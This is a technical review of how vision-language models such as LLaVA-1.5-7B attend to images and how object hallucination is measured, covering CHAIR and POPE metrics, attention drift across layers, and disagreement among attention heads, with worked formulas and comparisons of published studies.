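# Visual Attention Drift and Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models

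## How a vision-language model attends to an image, and how object hallucination is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text prompt and writes text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Object hallucination occurs when that text mentions an object that is not in the image. In an early example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning system captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although the photograph contains no bench.

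A bench is a reasonable guess for such a scene, which is part of the difficulty. In another of their cases, the caption was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contained no fork. A network given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while one given only the preceding words predicted fork, spoon or bowl. The fork seems to have come from the caption's wording rather than the picture, and researchers call this kind of influence a language prior.

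For every word they produce, current vision-language models compute attention weights, which set how heavily each part of the image counts towards that word. When a model names an object that is not in the image, researchers can ask whether faulty attention caused the error and whether the error can be detected from the attention weights alone. The answers can differ, since an unusual pattern of attention may reliably accompany an error without causing it.

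Answering either question requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from models with published weights and about 4 to 13 billion parameters, most often LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models of this size in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, and they caution that frontier models may hallucinate at different rates.

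### From image to word

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5. Its 7-billion-parameter version has the usual design of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts. It takes the image at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches. For each patch it outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Imp* (2024), which describes the same architecture, reports 576 vectors per image. The connector, a small two-layer network, then converts each vector to the size the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are the image tokens.

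The language model, Vicuna-7B, receives one sequence consisting of a fixed system prompt, the 576 image tokens and the user's text. The text is also split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The sequence passes through a stack of decoder layers (32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026)), and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors before it. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one (in most of these studies, the most probable), appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

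The model adds "bench" to a caption whenever that word has the highest probability based on the image tokens and the words so far, and no step in this loop checks the word against the picture.

Other models depart from this design in the number of image tokens they use, so attention figures are easier to compare within one model than between models. MiniGPT-4 passes only 32 image tokens to its language model (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*), and in Qwen3-VL-8B the number varies with the image.

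### Attention weights and attention maps

Information passes between tokens through attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. To process one position, it scores every token up to that position by taking the dot product of the position's query with the token's key and dividing by the square root of the key dimension, *d<sub>k</sub>*. The softmax function then raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Later tokens get a weight of zero because the model still has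 to predict them.

The attention weights relevant to the word "bench" are those at the last position before it, where the model predicts the word, because "bench" does not yet exist when the model computes them. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this explicitly in their definition in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*.

Each layer runs the attention operation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices for the queries, keys and values. For each generated token, each head gives a weight to every image token. Because the image tokens come from a 24-by-24 grid, one can draw the weights as a heat map over the picture. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each generated token has 1,024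 maps, or 589,824 weights on image tokens.

Attention maps can mislead. The vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a token from one corner of the image may carry information about the rest of it. A token's contribution also depends on the value vector that its attention weight multiplies, which may be large or small.

The most common way to condense the maps is to add up each one. The result is image attention, the total weight that a head gives to all image tokens. Jiang and colleagues call it the visual attention ratio (VAR) and define it, for head *h* in layer *ℓ* and generated token *y<sub>k</sub>*, as

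$$\mathrm{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_k^{(\ell,h)}(a_k,i)$$

Here *n* is the number of image tokens, *a<sub>k</sub>* is the position that predicts *y<sub>k</sub>*, and *A* holds the attention weights. *HALMES* (November 2026) still uses this definition. Since all of a head's weights sum to 1, image attention lies between 0 and 1, and more weight on text means less on the image. Jiang and colleagues average image attention over the heads in each layer, then sum over a chosen range of layers to get one number per token, the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR). For LLaVA-1.5-7B they use layers 5 to 18, counting from 0, so SVAR can range from 0 to 14.

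Image attention measures how much weight falls on the image, but not where in the image it falls. If a head gives the image 0.2 of its weight for each of two words, image attention is the same for both, even if the weight is all on one patch for the first word and spread evenly over 576 patches for the second. Wen and colleagues average the heads' maps in each layer and rescale the result to sum to 1, which keeps the location of the weight and discards the amount. A finding about the amount may not hold for the location, or vice versa.

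Neither quantity reveals what the image tokens contain. For that, researchers use the logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector as a word by applying the model's output layer to it early. For image token *i* at layer *ℓ*, with vector *v* and output matrix *W*, Jiang and colleagues compute

$$p(\mathcal{V}\mid v_i^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}(W_{\mathcal{V}}\,v_i^{\ell})$$

The result is a probability for every entry in the vocabulary 𝒱, and the most probable entry is the reading of that patch at that layer. The same method, applied to the vector the model uses to predict the next word, shows how the probabilities of candidate words change from layer to layer. The output layer was trained only on vectors from the last layer, so a meaningless reading at an early layer may mean either that the vector holds no information about the object or that it holds the information in a form the output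 layer cannot decode.

### Counting hallucinated objects

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the standard measure for captions, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of the three is absent from the image, so CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is 33%, and CHAIR<sub>S</sub> for this single caption is 100%. Over a larger set, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> also depends on how the absent objects are distributed across captions. If four captions mention ten objects in total and two are absent, CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is 20%. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> is 25% if both absent objects are in the same caption, and 50% if they are in different ones.

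The labels behind these scores come from string matching. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words onto 80 object types from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. For example, "player" becomes "person", and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the annotators' object labels or the captions people wrote for the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both, because the labels include "dining table" but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers often leave out objects in the scene.

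CHAIR matches strings without considering context, which leads to several errors that Chen and colleagues describe. If a caption says an empty park would be a great place for people to spend the afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. Words printed on a shirt can cause the same error, as can "orange" when it means the colour. CHAIR also misses counting errors, such as a caption that describes two people when the picture shows one. Chen and colleagues left "orange" out of their main analyses and reached the same conclusions when they included it, so this error does not seem to account for their results.

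CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, prompted the original LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, for "a short caption" and for "a brief description". With the second prompt, CHAIR<sub>I</sub> rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the average output length grew from 64.3 to 90.7. A longer caption gives the model more chances to make an error, so a method that shortens captions may lower CHAIR<sub>S</sub> without making the model more accurate.

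For studying attention, the label on each word matters more than the overall hallucination rate. Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images in detail and compared the objects it named with the annotations. They found 4,397 grounded tokens (naming objects that are present) and 1,842 hallucinated tokens (naming objects that are not). When a name spanned several tokens, they used only the first. Chen and colleagues did the same, and used only the first mention of each object in a caption. They also had to make sure that a search for "table" did not match "tablecloth", because they would then have measured attention for the wrong word.

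Li and colleagues proposed a different test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), partly to avoid parsing captions. It asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image, and the other half are about absent objects chosen in one of three ways: random sampling takes any absent object, popular sampling takes those most frequent in the dataset, and adversarial sampling takes those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. Popular and adversarial sampling target a weakness that Li and colleagues had found in four early models, where about half of the objects hallucinated in each image were among the ten most frequent in COCO.

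*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 27,000 questions, with six per image for each of three sampling procedures and 500 images from each of three datasets. Many attention studies use only the 9,000 questions about COCO images.

On POPE, a model that always answers "yes" sets a baseline of 50% accuracy and an F1 score of about 67%, where F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). In Li and colleagues' test with random sampling, the original LLaVA was close to this baseline. It answered "yes" 95% of the time and scored 54.4% accuracy and 68.7% F1. LLaVA-1.5-7B does much better, with F1 scores of 87.3% on random questions, 86.1% on popular ones and 84.2% on adversarial ones, according to Liu and colleagues.

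POPE also changes which token a researcher examines. In a caption, the researcher looks at the object's name, which the model produced unprompted. A POPE question already names the object, so the researcher looks at the model's "yes" or "no" instead. An attention pattern found in one setting may not appear in the other.

### Scoring a detector

A detector assigns each object token a score, and a good one gives hallucinated tokens higher scores than grounded ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random hallucinated token scores above a random grounded one. For example, two hallucinated and three grounded tokens form six pairs. If the hallucinated token has the higher score in five of them, AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, no matter how rare hallucinations are.

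AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how rare hallucinated tokens are. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the overall share of hallucinated tokens. In Chen and colleagues' captions, that share ranges from 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B to 26.2% for InstructBLIP-7B, with LLaVA-1.5-7B at 25.1%.

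Papers differ on which class they count as positive. Jiang and colleagues count grounded tokens as positive, and about 70% of their tokens are grounded, so random guessing scores about 70% on their precision-recall measure. Their precision-recall figures are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, even though both groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

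### What "drift" refers to

Papers use "drift", or a close equivalent, for at least five different changes in attention:

- Wen and colleagues mean layer-to-layer drift, the change in the distribution of attention over image tokens between two adjacent layers.
- Yang and colleagues mean a return, in the last layers, to the attention patterns of the earliest ones.
- Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *SAKED*, speak of drift across heads, or head disagreement, when heads in the same layer attend to different image regions for the same token.
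- The *SAKED* paper also tracks how far a head's map changes from one generated word to the next, under the name "visual focus distraction".
- Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, measure how far a head departs from the way it normally divides its attention between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output.

*HALMES* uses "visual attention drift" even more loosely, to mean weak reliance on the image in general. These quantities can vary independently. For example, the heads can disagree strongly about a token but in the same way in every layer, so their average map doesn't change and there is no layer-to-layer drift.

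## How attention moves from layer to layer

A model's attention to an image changes considerably between its first layer and its last, even when the word it produces is correct. Drift can help explain or detect hallucination only if it differs between grounded and hallucinated tokens, so it matters how attention normally moves through the layers. The two most detailed accounts of LLaVA-1.5-7B differ on this and on whether hallucinated objects get less attention.

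### Less image attention in layers 5 to 18

Jiang and colleagues based the earlier account on the object names in their 2,000 COCO captions. They averaged each head's image attention over the grounded tokens to find out where the model uses the image. This average stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26, counting from 0. Layer 0 also had high image attention, but this may be specific to LLaVA-1.5, since the similarly sized Shikra-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B lacked it.

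Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to divide layers 5 to 26 in two. In layers 5 to 18, the attention output gave the correct object's name a low probability, and the image tokens decoded to words unrelated to their patches. In layers 19 to 26, the probability was higher and the decoded words matched the patches. They concluded that layers 5 to 18 carry visual information from the image tokens to the position that will produce the object's name ("visual information enrichment"), and that layers 19 to 26 interpret it ("semantic refinement"). They attribute low-level image processing to layers 0 to 4 and grammar to layers 27 to 31.

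The evidence for this division is only suggestive. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the choice of borders "somewhat subjective", and the division relies on logit-lens readings, which are ambiguous in earlier layers.

Jiang and colleagues' main finding about hallucination doesn't depend on what the stages do. Image attention summed over layers 5 to 18 averaged 1.70 for grounded tokens and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or about 12% and 9% of a head's weight per layer. Their t-test statistic and token counts imply that the two averages are 0.9 standard deviations apart, so the two groups overlap a good deal, as their AUROC of 74% also implies. The size of the gap is more informative than the test's p-value of about 10<sup>-213</sup>, because with more than 6,000 tokens even a modest gap produces a tiny p-value.

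They repeated the comparison on three other models, choosing each model's layers from its own charts. The last column below is derived from their published test statistics in the same way.

| Model | Layers | Grounded | Hallucinated | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 0.81 |
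| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 5.86 | 5.43 | 0.63 |

Shikra-7B gives the image about half of its attention in these layers, several times as much as LLaVA-1.5-7B does, and has the smallest gap. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the measure is less sensitive when image attention is very high in nearly every layer.

*AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) later found a gap in the same direction in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 22,015 grounded and 9,473 hallucinated tokens from 10,000 COCO images. In layers 5 to 18, image attention was typically 1 to 1.5 times as high for grounded tokens as for hallucinated ones. The ratio was larger, typically 1.5 to 2.5, for attention to the text the model had already written. But that attention is averaged per written token, and hallucinated objects tend to come later in a caption, when the same total is spread over more tokens, so word position may explain part of this gap.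 *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) argues that word position also accounts for the gap in image attention.

In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged image attention over every layer and head of LLaVA-1.5-7B for more than 4,000 object mentions. They also found less attention for hallucinated objects, with a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. However, they measured attention from the object's own tokens, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured it from the position that predicts the first of those tokens. By the time the model processes the object's own tokens, it has already chosen the word, so some of the larger gap may arise after the error.

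### No difference in layers 19 to 26

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, reached a different conclusion from 500 COCO images and the same model. They count layers from 1, and they divide the 32 layers into four stages:

- In layers 1 and 2, attention is high on both the image and the text.
- In layers 3 to 19, text dominates and image attention is relatively low.
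- In layers 20 to 27, image attention rises and becomes dominant. They call this the image-attention stage.
- In layers 28 to 32, image attention falls again while the model organises its sentence.

Only tokens that name objects follow this pattern. After the first two layers, other words pay little attention to the image.

Wang and colleagues then compared grounded and hallucinated tokens within the image-attention stage and found no systematic difference in the amount of attention to the image. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with no statistically significant difference in any of the four models. Wang and colleagues concluded that too little visual attention does not cause object hallucination, and that what the attended regions contain matters more.

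Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the two groups tested different layers. They also number layers differently, so layers 20 to 27 in one account are layers 19 to 26 in the other. Jiang and colleagues tested the layers before this stage, and Wang and colleagues tested the stage itself. Hallucinated tokens could easily get less image attention in the earlier layers and an equal amount in the later ones.

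A small sample probably doesn't explain the null result. At the rate Jiang and colleagues observed, 500 captions would contain about 460 hallucinated tokens, enough to detect a gap of 0.9 standard deviations. However, Jiang and colleagues asked for a description "in detail", while Wang and colleagues asked only for a description. If word position contributes to the gap, a prompt that changes caption length could change the gap too.

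The supplement also makes the broader claim that the attention curves of grounded and hallucinated tokens are "highly similar" in all four models. This is harder to reconcile with the earlier study because the curves cover every layer, including 5 to 18. But the statistical comparison covers only the image-attention stage, and the curves are plotted on a scale from 0 to 1, where a difference between 0.12 and 0.09 would be hard to see. The curves therefore don't rule out the gap that Jiang and colleagues measured.

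### Where the two accounts still conflict

With both accounts numbered from 0, the borders after layers 18 and 26 coincide exactly. The main disagreement is about the layers before 19.

| Layers | Jiang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Low-level image processing | High attention to image and text |
| 2–4 | Low-level image processing | Text dominates |
| 5–18 | High image attention; the model gathers visual information | Text dominates; image attention is relatively low |
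| 19–26 | High image attention; the model interprets visual information | Image attention dominates; the model extracts visual evidence |
| 27–31 | Low image attention; grammar | Image attention falls; sentence organisation |

Part of the conflict over layers 5 to 18 is about wording, because an average image share of 12% for grounded tokens can be high compared with the last layers but low compared with the text's share or with the image's share in layers 19 to 26. The average also hides large differences between heads. Yang and colleagues mapped image attention in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that a small subset of heads in each layer accounts for most of it. A few heads in the middle layers may therefore attend strongly to the image while the rest attend mainly to text.

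The papers disagree more substantially about which layers gather visual evidence. If the model gathers it in layers 5 to 18, weak attention there could leave it with too little evidence when it chooses a word. This explanation is much weaker if the model gathers its evidence in layers 19 to 26, where hallucinated objects get as much attention as real ones. Wang and colleagues take the second view and regard the earlier layers as a source of noise for detectors. Jiang and colleagues' edits support the first view, since they reduced hallucination most when they changed attention in layers 5 to 18.

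Neither map of attention weights can settle this, because a weight doesn't show what information the value vector carries. A few heads with moderate weights in layer 10 could pass on the decisive evidence, while a much larger weight in layer 22 could add little.

The stages also vary between models. In the supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths*, the image-attention stage covers roughly layers 22 to 29 of 40 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 19 to 29 of 32 in Shikra-7B. In Qwen2-VL-7B it runs from about layer 15 to the last layer, 28, so there is no separate final stage in which attention leaves the image.

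*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines LaViDa-LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in the words of its answer over many steps instead of writing them from left to right. The paper reports no meaningful difference between grounded and hallucinated tokens in mean image attention, peak image attention or the spread of attention, in any of the three layers examined. The two groups differed much more in when the model settled on each word. In one example, it settled on "sofa", which was in the image, at step 19, and on the hallucinated "vase" and "clock" at steps 126 and 127. The analysis covers one model and did not examine individual heads, so it is limited evidence that the amount of attention matters less in diffusion models.

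### Measuring the change between adjacent layers

All these comparisons concern the amount of image attention, whereas layer-to-layer drift concerns its location.

Wen and colleagues measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let *A<sub>i</sub>* be the averaged and rescaled attention map of layer *i*, in which image token *x* has the share *p<sub>i</sub>*(*x*). The drift into layer *i* is the divergence of *A<sub>i</sub>* from *A<sub>i−1</sub>*:

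$$K_i=\sum_x p_i(x)\,\ln\left(\frac{p_i(x)}{p_{i-1}(x)}\right)$$

For example, take an image with only three regions, and suppose that one layer divides its image attention between them as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the next layer's division is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the drift is small:

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}\approx-0.09+0.12+0=0.03$$

If the next layer's division is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) instead, most of the attention has moved from the first region to the third, and the drift is far larger:

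$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}\approx-0.19+0.12+1.08\approx1.00$$

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on direction, so a move from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives 1.10, while the reverse move gives 1.00. The formula does not account for the positions of image tokens, so a shift to the neighbouring patch of the same dog can count as much as a shift to the opposite corner of the picture.

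A model with 32 layers yields 31 drift values for each token. Wen and colleagues plotted the average values for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 COCO images and found larger drift for hallucinated objects in the middle layers, particularly around layers 8 to 16. Drift in individual tokens for hallucinated objects peaked most often at layer 15, followed by layers 10 and 13.

These layers seem to come mostly before image attention peaks. Wang and colleagues place the peak at about layers 15 to 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B, the previous version of the model. If the two versions behave alike, the location of attention for hallucinated objects is least stable while the amount of image attention is still fairly low.

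Wen and colleagues interpret the extra drift as a sign of unstable visual grounding, but their profile fits at least two explanations. Unstable attention may leave the model without good visual evidence, so it guesses. Or the earlier words may already have made an object likely, and attention moves around because that object is not in the image. In the second case, the drift would accompany the error without causing it. The profile also compares averages without matching tokens by their position in the caption, a possible weakness it shares with the comparisons of image attention.

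The finding concerns a pattern across many layers more than a single sudden jump. In Wen and colleagues' detectors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full sequence of drift values worked much better than the largest value alone. The formula used to measure drift mattered less, since replacing KL divergence with cosine similarity, Euclidean distance or Pearson correlation lowered the average AUROC across three models by only one percentage point.

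### Two changes that the drift measure misses

The rescaling removes any change in total attention to the image. If one layer gives three image regions 0.21, 0.06 and 0.03 of its attention, or 0.30 in total, and the next gives them 0.021, 0.006 and 0.003, image attention has fallen by 90%. After rescaling, both layers have the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the drift is zero.

Drift can also be high when little attention moves. If the image gets only 1% of the attention in both layers, a move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) still gives a drift of 1.00, although it involves just 0.6% of the layer's total attention. A high drift value may therefore reflect a change that hardly affects the layer's output. Reporting drift and image attention together would help, especially for early and middle layers, where the image's share may be small.

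Averaging the heads hides a different kind of change. For example, a layer might have two heads that give the image equal weight, one attending to a dog and the other to a sofa. In the next layer, the first head might attend to the sofa and the second to the dog. The average attention is split equally between the dog and the sofa in both layers, so the drift is again zero. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so no single head has moved its attention. But the swap can still matter because each head has its own value matrix. A head that extracts colour, for instance, would pass on different information from the dog than from the sofa.

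Because Wen and colleagues average before they rescale, heads with high image attention also dominate the result. A head that puts half its attention on the image counts ten times as much as one that puts 5% there. If the extra movement in hallucinated tokens occurred mainly in heads with low image attention, it would barely affect the measure.

Opposite changes cancel out in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although in attention to the first token of the input rather than to regions of the image. Researchers call this token an attention sink because it often absorbs a large share of the attention weight regardless of content. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* reports that attention to the sink was higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones in 455 of the model's 1,024 heads and lower in the other 569. The average over all heads separated hallucinated from real object tokens no better than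 guessing, while a classifier that kept the heads separate did much better. A constant average is therefore weak evidence that the individual heads have not changed.

### A return to early patterns in the last layers

Drift between adjacent layers also can't show whether attention returns to a place it left earlier. A distribution that moves steadily across the image and one that moves away and comes back may have equally large steps between layers. Detecting a return requires comparing distant layers, which Yang and colleagues did for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

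They first classified each head by comparing its image attention, averaged over the text tokens, with that of the other heads in the same layer. A head is visually sensitive if its image attention is more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, and visually insensitive if it is more than one below. For example, in a layer with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.08, heads above 0.28 would be sensitive and heads below 0.12 would be insensitive. Most heads in such a layer would probably be in neither group.

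Yang and colleagues next drew attention maps for 100 COCO images from the attention weights of the last input token. In the middle layers, the sensitive heads concentrated on regions relevant to the prompt. In layer 1, the insensitive heads attended to what the researchers describe as background noise or uninformative parts of the image. The researchers treat the middle-layer map as a positive anchor, which marks where the model should attend, and the layer-1 map as a negative anchor.

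To follow attention between these two patterns, they calculated the Pearson correlation between each layer's map, averaged over all heads, and each anchor. A correlation near 1 means the same patches get above-average attention in both maps. Suppose the positive anchor gives three regions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the negative anchor gives them (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and a late layer gives them (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The late layer's correlation is −0.63 with the positive anchor and 0.99 with the negative. Across the 100 images, correlation with the middle-layer pattern fell in the final layers, while correlation with the layer-1 pattern rose.

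They also tracked entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread:

$$H(M)=-\sum_j M_j\log M_j$$

The entropy of an attention map that sums to 1 is 0 if all the weight is on one patch and about 6.36 if the weight is spread evenly over 576 patches. Entropy fluctuated across the layers, and some late layers had lower entropy than the middle ones. Yang and colleagues concluded that attention in these late layers was concentrating on the wrong regions because their maps resembled layer 1's, although low entropy would normally suggest a sharp focus.

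The entropy result is hard to interpret because the published formula does not rescale the attention maps to sum to 1, so entropy depends on the amount of attention the image gets as well as its spread. An even map over 576 patches has an entropy of about 2.27 if the image gets 30% of the attention, but only 0.87 if it gets 10%. Lower entropy in the late layers could therefore just reflect lower image attention. The correlations don't have this problem, since multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change them.

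From these results, Yang and colleagues conclude that hallucination stems from attention in late layers returning to the noise of early layers. But they averaged over all 100 images without separating hallucinated outputs from grounded ones, and they did not limit the measurements to positions just before an object's name. The data show that late attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B comes to resemble early attention on average, but not whether this happens more when the model makes an error.

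The late return to early locations may well be part of normal processing. Jiang and colleagues calculated their map of the layers from grounded tokens alone, and image attention still fell in layers 27 to 31. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention moves from the image to the text in these layers, with similar curves for grounded and hallucinated objects. By then the model may have extracted the relevant information from the image and be fitting the word into the sentence. The location of the remaining image attention would then have little effect on the output, and it could plausibly follow a default pattern shared with layer 1. However, both findings concern the amount of image attention, and a fall in the amount does not by itself cause a return to early locations.

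*Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that Qwen2-VL-7B's image attention stays high through the last layer, yet 31.4% of the model's captions contained a hallucinated object in tests by Wang and colleagues. Hallucination evidently does not require a late drop in image attention, though attention might still shift to a different part of the image in this model's late layers.

Yang and colleagues reduced hallucination by editing attention in the late layers. The edit could help by strengthening useful visual information, even if attention returns to early patterns as often in correct answers as in hallucinated ones.

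The closest thing to a direct test is a variant of Wen and colleagues' detector that replaces the drift between adjacent layers with a single number, the KL divergence between the first layer's attention and the last layer's. With this change, AUROC on yes/no questions about Pascal VOC, another collection of annotated photographs, fell from 94.9% to 88.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 92.1% to 84.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The detector appears to have kept its other inputs, including the probability of the model's answer, so the attention measure may contribute little to the remaining accuracy. The scores also don't show whether hallucinated answers had last-layer attention closer to the first layer's, as the late-return account predicts, or further from it. A proper test would calculate the correlation with layer 1 separately for grounded and hallucinated objects at similar positions in their captions.

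## How attention heads disagree within a layer

A layer's average attention map can look spread out either because each head spreads its attention over the whole image or because each head focuses sharply on a different place. Researchers have to examine the heads separately to tell which is happening. Several groups that did so report that heads disagree more when a model names an object that is not in the image, but much of their evidence consists of single examples. The largest head-by-head measurements are of how each head divides its attention between the image and the text, rather than how much the heads disagree.

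### Heads that attend to different objects

Jiang and colleagues gave an early example from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's caption correctly mentioned a bus but also mentioned people, who were not in the photograph. They plotted the attention maps of individual heads in layers 5 to 18, counting from 0. The heads attended to different details of the bus for the word "bus", but to different objects for "people".

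Jiang and colleagues speculate that the heads pass on a mixture of features from several objects, which later layers then misidentify as an object that is not there. The main text shows only one case, and the supplement adds two figures with more examples from the same model. The researchers had 6,239 labelled object tokens but report no measure of head disagreement across them, so it is unclear how often heads disagree when an object is absent, or when it is present.

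Like layer-to-layer drift, scatter among heads could result from the hallucination. When a model describes people who aren't in the image, its heads have no people to converge on and may instead attend to windows, doorways and other places where people tend to be.

Scatter may not accompany every hallucination. *Same Attention, Different Truths* links hallucinated objects to regions that get high attention, and reports that masking these regions eliminated the hallucination. This suggests that a model can attend strongly to particular regions and still name the wrong object. The paper concentrates on the mid-to-late layers, where image attention peaks, so its finding doesn't rule out scatter in earlier layers.

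Two larger comparisons found more dispersed attention for hallucinated tokens. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averaged the attention maps across heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B on a random sample of COCO images, then measured their entropy. Hallucinated tokens had higher entropy on average, but their distribution had two peaks and a long tail, whereas grounded tokens formed a single peak at low entropy. Dispersed attention may therefore characterise only some hallucinations. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also averaged across heads and, on 4,000 COCO images, found the greater dispersion in the early and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B.

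Hallucinated tokens had higher entropy in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the amount of image attention probably doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues did not rescale the maps, so less image attention would lower the entropy, and hallucinated tokens tend to get less image attention in this model's middle layers.

Neither comparison shows that the heads disagreed, because both began by averaging them. If each head's map *P<sub>h</sub>* sums to 1, the entropy of the average map *P̄* of *N* heads splits exactly into two parts:

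$$H(\bar P)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}H(P_h)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(P_h\,\|\,\bar P)$$

The entropy of the average attention map combines how diffuse the individual heads are with how far they differ from their average. Suppose one head puts all its image attention on a dog and another puts all its attention on a sofa. The average map is split evenly between the two objects and has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of which comes from disagreement. If each head instead splits its attention evenly between the dog and the sofa, the average map is the same, but the disagreement is zero.

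Li and colleagues calculated the second part, averaged over layers, but used it to study how head disagreement relates to the model's uncertainty about the next word, measured as the entropy of its predicted probabilities. They sorted tokens by disagreement, divided them into groups and compared the uncertainty of each group. Uncertainty rose with disagreement for both hallucinated and grounded tokens. They conclude that disagreement goes with reduced accuracy, but the analysis only links it to uncertainty. A model may be uncertain about a real object because it is small, partly hidden or hard to name, and its heads may then disagree even though the word is correct.

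### Scoring the overlap between heads

*SAKED*, by a different group, scores agreement directly. For each generated word, the method first selects some of the heads in each layer, then measures how much their attention maps overlap. The overlap between the maps *A* and *B* of two heads is their "SoftIoU", a version of the intersection-over-union measure that researchers use to compare regions of an image:

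$$\mathrm{SoftIoU}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i\min(A_i,B_i)}{\sum_i\max(A_i,B_i)}$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose one head divides its attention over three regions as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The smaller values from each region add up to 0.9 and the larger ones to 1.1, so the overlap is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the second head instead divides its attention as (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the sums are 0.4 and 1.6, and the overlap falls to 0.25.

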